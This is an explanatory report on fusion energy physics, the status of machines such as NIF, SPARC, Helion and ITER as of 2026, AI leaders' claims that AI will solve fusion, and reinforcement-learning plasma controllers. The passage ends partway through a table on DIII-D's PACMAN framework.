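# Whether Advanced AI Could Solve Nuclear Fusion, and Who Would Gain Power If It Did

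## What would it mean to solve fusion, and how close is it?

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The products weigh slightly less than the nuclei that went in, and the missing mass appears as energy. Fusion heats the Sun and gives hydrogen bombs much of their force. Since the 1950s, physicists have tried to control it so that a power plant could turn the heat into electricity. Fusion is attractive because a kilogram of fuel would release roughly ten million times as much energy as a kilogram of coal, without carbon dioxide.

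Leaders of AI companies often name fusion among the problems that advanced AI will solve, and add that abundant energy would then benefit everyone. How close fusion is to being solved depends on what "solve" means. A laser physicist could fairly say that an experiment in December 2022 solved it, while the manager of an electricity grid might not consider it solved until at least the middle of the century.

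### The reaction and the conditions it needs

Most projects plan to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium is plentiful in sea water, but tritium is so rare that a plant would have to make its own. When the two nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron and release 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, of which the neutron carries 14.1 MeV and the helium nucleus 3.5 MeV.

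The neutron has no electric charge, so a magnetic field can't hold it. It flies out of the fuel into the surrounding wall, where engineers have to collect its energy as heat and where it gradually damages the material. The helium nucleus is charged, so it stays behind and heats the fuel, but this means only a fifth of the energy released helps keep the reaction going.

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in a gas requires a high temperature. At the temperatures required, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. The British physicist J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955 how hot the plasma must be, and *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces his argument. A plasma loses energy by radiation and gains it from the helium nuclei that fusion produces. Both rates grow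 with the square of the density, so whether the gain exceeds the loss depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million degrees, a deuterium–tritium plasma always radiates more energy than it gains from the helium nuclei, however much it is compressed.

Heat also leaks out by conduction. Physicists measure how well a plasma is insulated by its energy confinement time, the time it would take to lose as much heat as it holds. A plasma with a confinement time of a fraction of a second can still last for minutes if the heating stays on, just as a draughty house can stay warm all winter if the boiler keeps running.

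Fusion researchers usually judge a plasma by its triple product, which is its density, temperature and confinement time multiplied together. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that an idealised deuterium–tritium plasma needs a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ (in keV-seconds per cubic metre) for the fusion power to equal the heating power that the fuel absorbs. It needs about six times that, 2.9 × 10²¹, for ignition, the point at which the helium nuclei produced by fusion keep the plasma hot without outside heating. Both minimums occur at around 160 million degrees. At that temperature, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, would need a confinement time of about two seconds to ignite. A laser-driven capsule holds together for only roughly a ten-billionth of a second, so it must be many billions of times denser than that plasma.

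Higher density can make up for shorter confinement time, and vice versa, but neither can make up for low temperature, so a high triple product can mislead. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. One of its shots passed 10²¹, which looks like break-even on a chart, but the fuel was at only about 30 million degrees. Very hot fuel can also make the triple product misleading. It helped the American tokamak TFTR set the triple-product record that it still holds among tokamaks, but the European machine JET got more fusion energy for its heating with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu advise checking the temperature behind any triple-product claim, which seems right, particularly when the claim comes from a company raising money.

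### Ways to hold a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. The magnets create a field that runs the long way around the ring, and a current of up to millions of amperes through the plasma twists the field, so that particles spiral around the ring instead of drifting into the wall. Tokamaks have the best record of any magnetic fusion machine, but the current they depend on can become unstable and collapse within thousandths of a second, dumping its energy into the structure.

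A stellarator is also a ring, but the shape of its external magnets twists the magnetic field. It needs no large plasma current, so it avoids that kind of collapse and can in principle run continuously. Its contorted coils are hard to design and harder to build accurately. Researchers use the largest stellarator, Wendelstein 7-X in Germany, to study confinement, and it does not burn tritium.

Laser fusion relies on the fuel's own inertia, rather than magnetic fields, to hold it in place. In the version that has worked best, laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule in the middle, driving the rest of the capsule inwards. A hot spot at the centre ignites, and the burn spreads into the colder, denser fuel around it before the fuel flies apart. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, less than 1% of the laser energy ends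 up in the imploding fuel, so a capsule has to ignite to release more energy than the lasers delivered.

A varied group of pulsed machines lies between these extremes. They form a plasma with magnetic fields and then crush it quickly, some with a stronger magnetic field and others with a collapsing metal wall. The compression has to heat the plasma faster than heat escapes, which is difficult. The company General Fusion once imploded a chamber with high explosive, which raised the electron density of the plasma inside almost two-hundredfold but warmed the nuclei by about 5% at best. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the compression took 139 millionths of a second, while the electrons lost their heat in about 50.

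### Four senses of "solved"

In the weakest sense, solving fusion means achieving scientific gain. Physicists measure this as Q, the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel (or, for lasers, to the target), with Q = 1 as break-even. A stricter test is net electricity, which requires a plant to have some left to sell after powering all its own equipment. The plant must then run reliably for years, which is difficult because a single failure inside the plasma chamber could take months to repair. In the strongest sense, solving fusion means producing electricity cheaply enough for utilities to build such plants in large numbers, which might not happen even if a machine passed all the other tests.

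The gap between scientific gain and net electricity is larger than it sounds. Suppose the heating equipment is 50% efficient, so it draws two units of electricity for every unit of heat it puts into the plasma, and the turbines turn 40% of the heat they receive into electricity. The heat that leaves the plasma is the fusion energy plus the one unit that was put in.

| Q | Heat out | Electricity made | Electricity used for heating | Left over |
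|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.4 | 2 | 2.4 |

So at Q = 1, the plant loses more than half of the electricity it draws. It breaks even at Q = 4, and at Q = 10 it has 2.4 units of electricity left for each unit of heating, some of which must power its magnets, cooling plant and vacuum pumps. This method comes from Wurzel and Hsu, whose rule of thumb is that Q multiplied by the heating efficiency should be at least 10 in a practical plant. Magnetic machines would therefore need a Q of about 20 or more. Laser fusion would need about 100, because they expect even a power plant's lasers to turn only a tenth of their electricity into light.

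Q = 10 also matters for physics. At that point the helium nuclei supply two thirds of the plasma's heat and outside equipment supplies the rest, so the plasma largely heats itself. No magnetic machine has operated in that state, and one of the main aims of the next tokamaks is to find out how such a plasma behaves.

### Where the machines stand in late 2026

The only machine to have passed Q = 1 is the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, which reached a gain of about 1.5 on 5 December 2022. Its best shot came on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13, according to the annual report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. The laboratory credited a better-made target and better laser delivery. It still listed 8.6 megajoules as the record in March 2026.

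This result has been repeated several times and settles the question of scientific gain. The 8.6 megajoules would bring about 25 litres of water to the boil. But the lasers use far more energy than that. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), summarising a Financial Times article, reports that they consumed about 422 megajoules for the 2022 shot. Only about half of one per cent of that electricity reached the target as light. With lasers like those and a 40% efficient turbine, a plant would need a gain of around 500 to break even. With the 10% efficiency that Wurzel and Hsu expect from more modern lasers, the break-even gain falls to 24. That is still about six times the record, and a plant would have to repeat the shot several times a second.

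After debris began to damage NIF's optics, its managers cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9, below the level of the record shot. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes a plan to begin restoring 2.05 megajoules in the summer of 2026. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should start operating in 2032 if it is funded, and Brunton, who directs the facility, expects it to yield more than 30 megajoules, a gain above 11. The facility's jobs do not include selling electricity, and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which approved the upgrade in April 2026, presents it as a tool for maintaining the weapons stockpile (NNSA, 2026).

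Magnetic machines have an older and lower record, Q = 0.64, which JET in Britain set in 1997. In 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in a single pulse, more than any other fusion experiment, but at a gain of only 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu point out that those later experiments were designed to produce long pulses and prepare for ITER, not to set a record gain.

SPARC may be the first tokamak to pass Q = 1. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a 2018 spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is assembling it near Boston. The company is relying on magnets made from a newer kind of superconductor, which produce a much stronger field and so allow a smaller machine. Its engineers predict 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power and a gain above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). An earlier article, the IET's *First component installed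 in commercial fusion plant ahead of 2027 energy generation*, put the output at up to 140 megawatts, in bursts of 10 seconds. Despite that article's title, SPARC is an experiment and will not sell electricity.

2027 looks like the safer start date for SPARC, though the company's statements differ slightly. In late August, Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, said on the company's blog that operation would start "in coming months". Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* reports that the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, has put SPARC at roughly 80% built, with construction to finish in early to mid 2027. Another company post, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS begins preparing a home for our 100 million degree fusion plasma*, also gives 2027. The first plasma will be a low-power test, and the attempt on Q = 1 will come some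 way after it. Shankland quotes the company's head of plasma physics as saying that a machine built for Q above 10 has margin to spare at 1. The argument is reasonable, and tokamak physics is understood well enough that a failure to reach Q = 1 would be a surprise. A later plant in Virginia, ARC, is meant to produce net electricity. The company wants it to deliver about 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s, which leaves little time to learn from SPARC.

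Helion, a company in Washington state, has promised electricity sooner than any rival but has recently become vaguer about it. Its pulsed machines fire two rings of plasma into each other and squeeze the merged plasma with a magnetic field. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the field and drives a current directly, without steam or turbines. Neuhauser (2026) traced the change in the company's wording in an Axios article, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Helion once expected its prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024. Its stated goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity, even if the machine consumes more than it produces. Meeting that goal would not solve fusion in any of the four senses.

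Helion is building its commercial plant, Orion, to supply Microsoft. The company used to say that it would produce electricity by 2028. Its website now says that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining the phrase. Jackie Siebens, a Helion executive, told a conference in the summer of 2026 that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and Neuhauser gives 2029 or 2030 as the earliest date. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether the plant must also supply electricity by then.

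Helion's approach does have one advantage on paper, because it could produce net electricity without reaching scientific gain. By Wurzel and Hsu's calculation, a machine that recovers 95% of the energy leaving the plasma and puts it back with 90% efficiency can produce net electricity at Q = 0.5. The Q needed to break even depends heavily on those two efficiencies. It is about 0.17 with 95% and 90%, 0.56 with 80% for both, and 4 with the 40% and 50% of the earlier example.

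Two plasma physicists doubt that the fusion part will work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem wrong "by orders of magnitude", though he admits he is pessimistic about every fusion company. Karl Lackner questioned whether the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which the design requires. Helion replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than past machines did, and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool. Measurements from Polaris could settle much of this, but Helion publishes much less about its research than its competitors do. Until it publishes more, its 2028 date deserves less weight than SPARC's 2027 date.

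ITER, the largest fusion project, is a tokamak that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in the south of France. Its stated goal is a gain of at least 10 with deuterium and tritium. This is scientific gain, since ITER will have no turbines to generate electricity. The project dropped its original 2025 date for first plasma because keeping it would have meant running a machine with known defects, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the current plan, from 2024, starts research with deuterium alone in 2034 and reaches full plasma current in 2036. Deuterium–tritium operation follows in 2039, four years later than the old date given by Bécoulet, the project's chief scientist.

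Assembly has gone well since then, but the 2039 date hasn't changed. The machine's core has nine modules, each about as tall as a five-storey building. The sixth went in almost six months early, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July, and the seventh followed on 25 and 26 November. ITER plans to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

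China is also building its own tokamak, BEST, in Hefei. As of 2025, its builders aimed to complete it in 2027, to pass Q = 1 with deuterium and tritium, and to demonstrate some electricity from fusion around 2030. If both schedules hold, either BEST or SPARC could be the first magnetic machine to reach scientific gain. Like Polaris, BEST could demonstrate electricity without producing net electricity.

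No one has yet produced net electricity from fusion, and informed people disagree about how far off it is. TechSpot reports that Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could do it by the late 2030s. Cowley would then allow about ten years of testing, and thinks a commercial reactor is more likely around mid-century. Bécoulet expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, too short to supply a grid. The companies' dates are five to twenty years earlier, depending on which sense of "solved" one compares. These dates are targets set by firms that need to raise money, and past delays at both Helion and ITER suggest adding some years. All these estimates assume roughly the present pace of research, which AI might change.

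### Specialised and general-purpose models

"AI" in fusion covers two different kinds of model. A specialised model is a machine-learning system that engineers train for one task, such as steering a plasma. It might take in readings from magnetic sensors and set the coil voltages thousands of times a second. It learns from past experiments or simulations and can be faster and more precise than any person at its task, but it can do nothing else. A general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, learns from a vast range of text and other material. It can read papers, write simulation code, check a derivation or propose an experiment, in fusion or any other field. It is far too slow to steer a plasma directly, though it could help write the program that does.

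Specialised and general-purpose models also improve for different reasons. A specialised model improves mainly when fusion researchers give it better data, which come from a small number of machines that are expensive to run. General-purpose models improve because the AI industry spends enormous sums on them, regardless of what fusion researchers do.

The distinction between them isn't always clear. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a tool for designing NIF targets that its researchers built around a specially trained language model. In one demonstration, the tool took a hand-drawn sketch of a fuel capsule and a request in ordinary English, wrote the input files for a physics code, and ran thousands of simulations on a supercomputer to arrive at a new design. The language model handled the request and the set-up, while a conventional program written by people simulated the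 physics. Another team at NIF has used generative AI to make more than 98,000 fault records from 22 years searchable by meaning, so that an operator with a broken component can find out what fixed it last time.

When the heads of AI companies talk about AI solving fusion, they nearly always mean general-purpose AI, and usually a future version. A specialised controller that holds a plasma steady is a real achievement, but weak evidence that general-purpose AI will solve fusion.

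## Who expects AI to solve fusion, and what do they argue?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the fullest version of the claim. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he treats AlphaFold as a pattern for the rest of science. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic make broader claims about energy and the pace of research that, if correct, would also apply to fusion.

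### What the AI leaders have said

Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree in which a few "root node problems" open up whole new branches of research once solved. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between two Google executives, gives protein structure as a solved example and names fusion among the problems DeepMind picks for the same reason.

Hassabis described the payoff in most detail in an April 2025 interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). He used "radical abundance" to mean solving "fusion and/or optimal batteries and/or superconductors". He said energy should cost "basically zero" if AI helped to solve all three. Desalination would then end water shortages, and rocket fuel could come from sea water. Asteroid mining would eventually ease shortages of materials, though he allowed decades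 for building the infrastructure.

His political claim builds on this. He argues that when resources are limited, one side can gain only what another loses, and that this is a major source of conflict and inequality. Abundant energy would remove much of the scarcity and so make politics less zero-sum. Perrigo objected that land would still be finite and that somebody would still get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power and would have to deal with that through politics. He also admitted that he hadn't spent much time on how the wealth would be shared.

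Hassabis's statements from 2026 are broadly similar. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in February he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with new materials solving the energy crisis through fusion or solar power. In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he spoke of "a non-zero sum world for the first time in humanity's existence" and said that no economic system yet tried would suit it. He was more careful in his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he wrote that AI would help develop new clean energy sources and that we "could even" reach a point where resources no longer limit progress.

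Fusion is one of several advances Hassabis expects from AI, and he doesn't always put it first. In Versolexis, an unofficial transcript of a DeepMind podcast from December 2025, he calls fusion "the holy grail" and adds that solar is "very promising too". According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he would like to point a human-level AI at the fundamental questions of physics, and that the public would probably notice the benefits first in health. His broader prediction is abundant clean energy, with fusion as the most dramatic way to get it, and that could come true through solar panels and batteries even if fusion stayed unsolved.

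Altman also writes about energy in general in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). He calls intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress". In his account, intelligence supplies ideas and energy supplies the ability to carry them out. He expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and says that with both, "and good governance", people could in theory have anything else.

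Amodei's best-known prediction, from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He also warned there that slow experiments and scarce data would limit what intelligence could do. Anyone who applies the same speed-up to fusion needs a separate argument that fusion resembles biology in the relevant ways.

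### What they stand to gain

All three run companies that need enormous investment, and it is easier to raise money for a technology that promises to end scarcity than for one that does routine office work. Hassabis suggested at Stanford that some of his peers' messaging might have "ulterior motives", such as raising money, and he told Perrigo that people had watered down the definition of human-level AI for similar reasons. His own employer also has a financial interest in optimism about AI. Lichtenberg writes that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by about 65% in 2025 as its AI models improved. Google has also invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and in 2025 it agreed to buy half the planned output of the company's ARC plant.

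Altman's interest in fusion is more personal, since he put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021. OpenAI also needs a great deal of electricity. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explains why energy is the binding constraint on making more chips. Promising limitless energy later also helps to justify how much energy data centres use now. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, though sympathetic, called him "hardly a disinterested observer". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi, a harsher critic, interpreted Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade people that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

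None of this makes the claim false. These executives see their companies' models before the public does, and they sometimes argue against their short-term commercial interests. For example, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wants a body with the power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. The executives' views deserve the most weight on how capable AI will become, and much less on what a power plant will cost, because they have no special expertise in that.

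### The argument in five premises

None of the three sets the argument out step by step. To get from better AI to a better life for most people by way of fusion, it needs at least these premises:

1. AI will match or exceed the best human researchers.
2. The main obstacles to fusion are problems that such researchers could solve.
3. Once a design works, companies and governments will build it widely.
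4. The electricity will be cheap.
5. Cheap energy will benefit people broadly.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. So someone can find every premise plausible and still think the whole argument probably fails. Because Hassabis's definition says "and/or", better batteries could satisfy it by delivering cheap energy even if fusion failed, but that doesn't make the claim about fusion more likely to be true.

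Unsolved research problems are the best test of whether AI can match top researchers, and the strongest evidence so far comes from mathematics. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved in 88 hours one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Hassabis has a similar worry. His test is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1910 could come up with general relativity, and in the conversation with Manyika he said the answer was "clearly no".

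This weakness should matter less in fusion than in pure mathematics. Fusion researchers already know most of the questions, such as how to stop a plasma from collapsing or what to make the wall from, but not the answers. Patel similarly argues that AI is well suited to AI research, because AI researchers mostly want methods that work, much more than new theory. But a computer can check a proof and a training run can test an idea about AI, while testing many fusion ideas requires a machine that takes years to build. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence for fusion than it first appears.

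It is harder to judge whether such researchers could remove the main obstacles to fusion. A useful starting point is the three conditions that Hassabis and Manyika say DeepMind looks for in a problem. It should involve searching a huge number of combinations, have enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and have a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Stellarator coils meet all three reasonably well, since they could take countless shapes and physicists can score each one by simulation. A reactor wall that must survive years of neutron bombardment meets them poorly, because nobody has run a fusion plant and there is little data to learn from.

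AlphaFold had two advantages that fusion lacks. Experimentalists had already spent decades working out about 150,000 protein structures, which was just enough to train the model. Its predictions were also the finished product. DeepMind could predict some 200 million structures in a year and put them in a free database, whereas even the best reactor design would still have to be built. ITER lost years to defective parts, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not the main obstacle to fusion. But a better design might have been easier to manufacture, so the delays don't rule out a large role for better thinking.

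Other inventions offer evidence on the premise about building widely, and a recent example comes from Hassabis's own companies. DeepMind solved the protein problem in 2020. Isomorphic Labs, which he founded in 2021 to turn the work into medicines, has raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors. 澎湃新闻 reports that, as of October 2026, it was still planning to apply for its first clinical trial by the end of the year. A first test in people would therefore come about six years after the breakthrough, with approval and sale still to follow. Drugs face long safety trials, but a fusion plant needs a licence, a site, a supply chain and several years of construction.

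The price of fusion electricity depends on what a plant costs to build and repair, how long it lasts and how often it runs. Fuel is a small part of the total cost, so abundant fuel does not by itself make energy cost "basically zero". A good test would be to compare the cost of the first few plants with that of solar panels and batteries bought in the same year, since AI should have improved those too.

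Whether people would benefit broadly depends on ownership and politics, and the AI leaders offer the least detail on this question. At Stanford, Hassabis said it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to gain from AI. He asked how everyone could benefit and called for concrete answers, but didn't give one. Altman addresses the problem only with the phrase "good governance", in brackets.

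### Forecasts about AI and forecasts about fusion

Forecasters usually treat AI and fusion separately, so a date for one can easily be mistaken for a date for the other. Most of the AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In April 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away. At Stanford in 2026 he said it would arrive around 2030, give or take a year, and by October his estimate was two to three years.

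Patel has changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He expects AI first to become as good as the best people at AI research, and then to use that ability to improve itself quickly. Readers objected, including one who uses AI at work and sees no sign of this. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had himself spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

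Two researchers disagreed about the same feedback loop later that month in a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI could make many years of progress in months by improving its own software, with a fixed stock of chips and hardly any new data from the outside world. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this. His median date for full automation, which is probably a more demanding standard than AGI, is 2040. Even so, he appears to expect automation much sooner than he did in April 2025, when he defended a forecast of about 30 years for the automation of all remote work on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

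| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 2026 | ARC supplies the grid | Early 2030s |
| Cowley | 2026 | Pilot fusion plant produces net electricity | Late 2030s |
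| Cowley | 2026 | Commercial fusion reactor | Around 2050 |
| Hassabis | February 2026 | "Golden era", with fusion or solar breakthroughs | 2036–2041 |

Forecasts of when AI will match human researchers have moved earlier over the past two years, while ITER's dates have moved later and Helion's have become vaguer. Even Erdil's forecast of 2040 is earlier than the date by which Cowley, the head of the Princeton laboratory, expects a commercial reactor. The other four premises of the argument that AI will bring fusion forward are therefore more open to question than the one about how soon AI will match human researchers.

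Only the last row of the table connects AI and energy, and Hassabis leaves roughly a decade between AGI and the golden era. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade, the same tenfold acceleration that Hassabis describes. That figure is for technology as a whole, so applying it to fusion is only an illustration. Cowley's commercial reactor is about 25 years away, which would shrink to two and a half years if every step went ten times faster. But Cowley's schedule includes about ten years of testing a pilot plant. If the testing had to run at its normal pace and everything else went ten times faster, the reactor would arrive after eleven and a half years, in 2038.

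## What has AI done in running fusion machines?

AI systems have steered real plasmas in several tokamaks. All of these systems are specialised models, and most are small and fast. The experiments are the best evidence so far of what machine learning can do for fusion in practice.

### Why a plasma needs constant control

Physicists run today's tokamaks in short pulses, or shots. On DIII-D, a large tokamak in San Diego, a shot typically lasts four or five seconds. The control system has to keep adjusting the magnets, heating and gas supply throughout the shot, because small disturbances can grow very quickly. For example, a plasma that is taller than it is wide holds heat better than a round one, but it tends to drift up or down, and the drift can end the shot in less than a thousandth of a second. Changes in the temperature profile take a tenth of a second or more, which is still too quick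 for people. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) quotes Andy Rothstein, a Princeton graduate student who builds plasma controllers, as saying that a focused human operator responds in seconds.

If control fails, the plasma can suddenly collapse, which is called a disruption. In a lecture on machine learning in fusion, Rea (2026) traced disruptions to instabilities that appear when operators push a plasma close to its limits, and to faults in the control system. Existing tokamaks regularly survive disruptions. ITER will hold far more energy, and Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage its plasma-facing parts.

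Engineers normally calculate the coil currents for a shot in advance, then add separate feedback loops that each correct one quantity, such as the plasma's height. This usually works, but the loops can interfere with one another, and engineers have to redo much of the design whenever physicists want a plasma of a different shape.

### Learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning replaces much of that design work with trial and error. A program observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a score, called a reward, for how good the result was, without being told which action was right. Over many attempts, it adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. Trial and error on a real tokamak would be slow and could wreck it, so the program practises in a simulator. A Princeton researcher quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear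 fusion reactions* compared this to a pilot training for a long time in a flight simulator before flying a plane.

DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center were the first to control a tokamak's magnets with such a program. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes how they trained it in a simulator that calculates how a plasma's shape and current respond to voltages on the coils. The state was the machine's measurements and the targets for the shot. The action, chosen 10,000 times a second, was a voltage for each of the 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The reward measured how closely the plasma matched the desired current, position and shape, with penalties for breaking the machine's limits. After training, the team ran the neural network on TCV with no further tuning.

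A controller trained in an imperfect simulator can learn strategies that work only there. To prevent this, the team varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance during training, over ranges taken from past experiments, and added the delays and noise of real equipment. They also stopped a simulated run whenever it entered conditions the simulator was known to model poorly.

On TCV, the controller took a plasma through a standard sequence of changes with a typical error of 0.5% in the current and less than a centimetre in the position of the boundary, against targets of 3% and two centimetres. The controller also produced several unusual shapes, and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues thought that conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after much more design work, so the main gain was in engineers'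 time. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists later demonstrations of magnetic control by reinforcement learning on DIII-D and on three Chinese machines.

### Keeping a plasma from tearing

The TCV controller managed the outside of the plasma. Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on DIII-D to prevent tearing instabilities, which occur inside it. The magnetic field in a tokamak forms nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion, that keep heat in. In a tearing instability, some of these surfaces break and heat leaks across them. These instabilities are the leading cause of disruptions and are hard to suppress once they have started.

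Physics codes that calculate tearing are far too slow to use during a shot. The team instead used a neural network, trained on earlier DIII-D experiments, which predicts the plasma's pressure and its "tearability", the likelihood of a tearing instability, 25 milliseconds ahead. This network also served as the simulator in which the controller practised. If β is the predicted pressure (in a standard normalised unit), T the predicted tearability and k a threshold that the researchers choose, the reward R is:

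R = β if T is below k, and R = k − T otherwise.

With k = 0.5, a pressure of 2.3 gives a reward of 2.3 when tearability is 0.4, but −0.1 when tearability is 0.6. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure while keeping tearability just under the threshold. It could adjust two things, the total power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and how triangular the plasma's cross-section is.

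| Control method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Pressure target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Conventional | Pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| Reinforcement learning | k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s |
| Reinforcement learning | k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| Reinforcement learning | k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, but at higher risk |

With k = 0.5, the controller did better over the whole shot than the cautious conventional setting and avoided the disruption that ended the shot with the ambitious setting. The most cautious controller failed after reducing the beam power to a minimum that the operators had set for another reason and that its training had not included. The prediction network forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but by then the controller could not reduce the power further.

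Seo and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The comparison used one shot per setting, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would work.

### PACMAN

By 2025, researchers had built many such controllers, mostly as one-off demonstrations. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025; published in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026) describes a common framework for them called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning). PACMAN collects and checks the tokamak's measurements, passes them to one or more models, turns the models' outputs into commands, and limits those commands to a safe range before sending them on. The cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds. The paper reports five experiments.

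| Task | What the system adjusted | Time the model took (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a pressure target and create an insulating layer inside the plasma | Beam and microwave heating | 0.8 |
| Avoid tearing | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; it warned another controller | 0.2 |
| Suppress waves that fast particles drive | Beam heating | 0.65 |
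| Match target profiles of density and rotation | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 |

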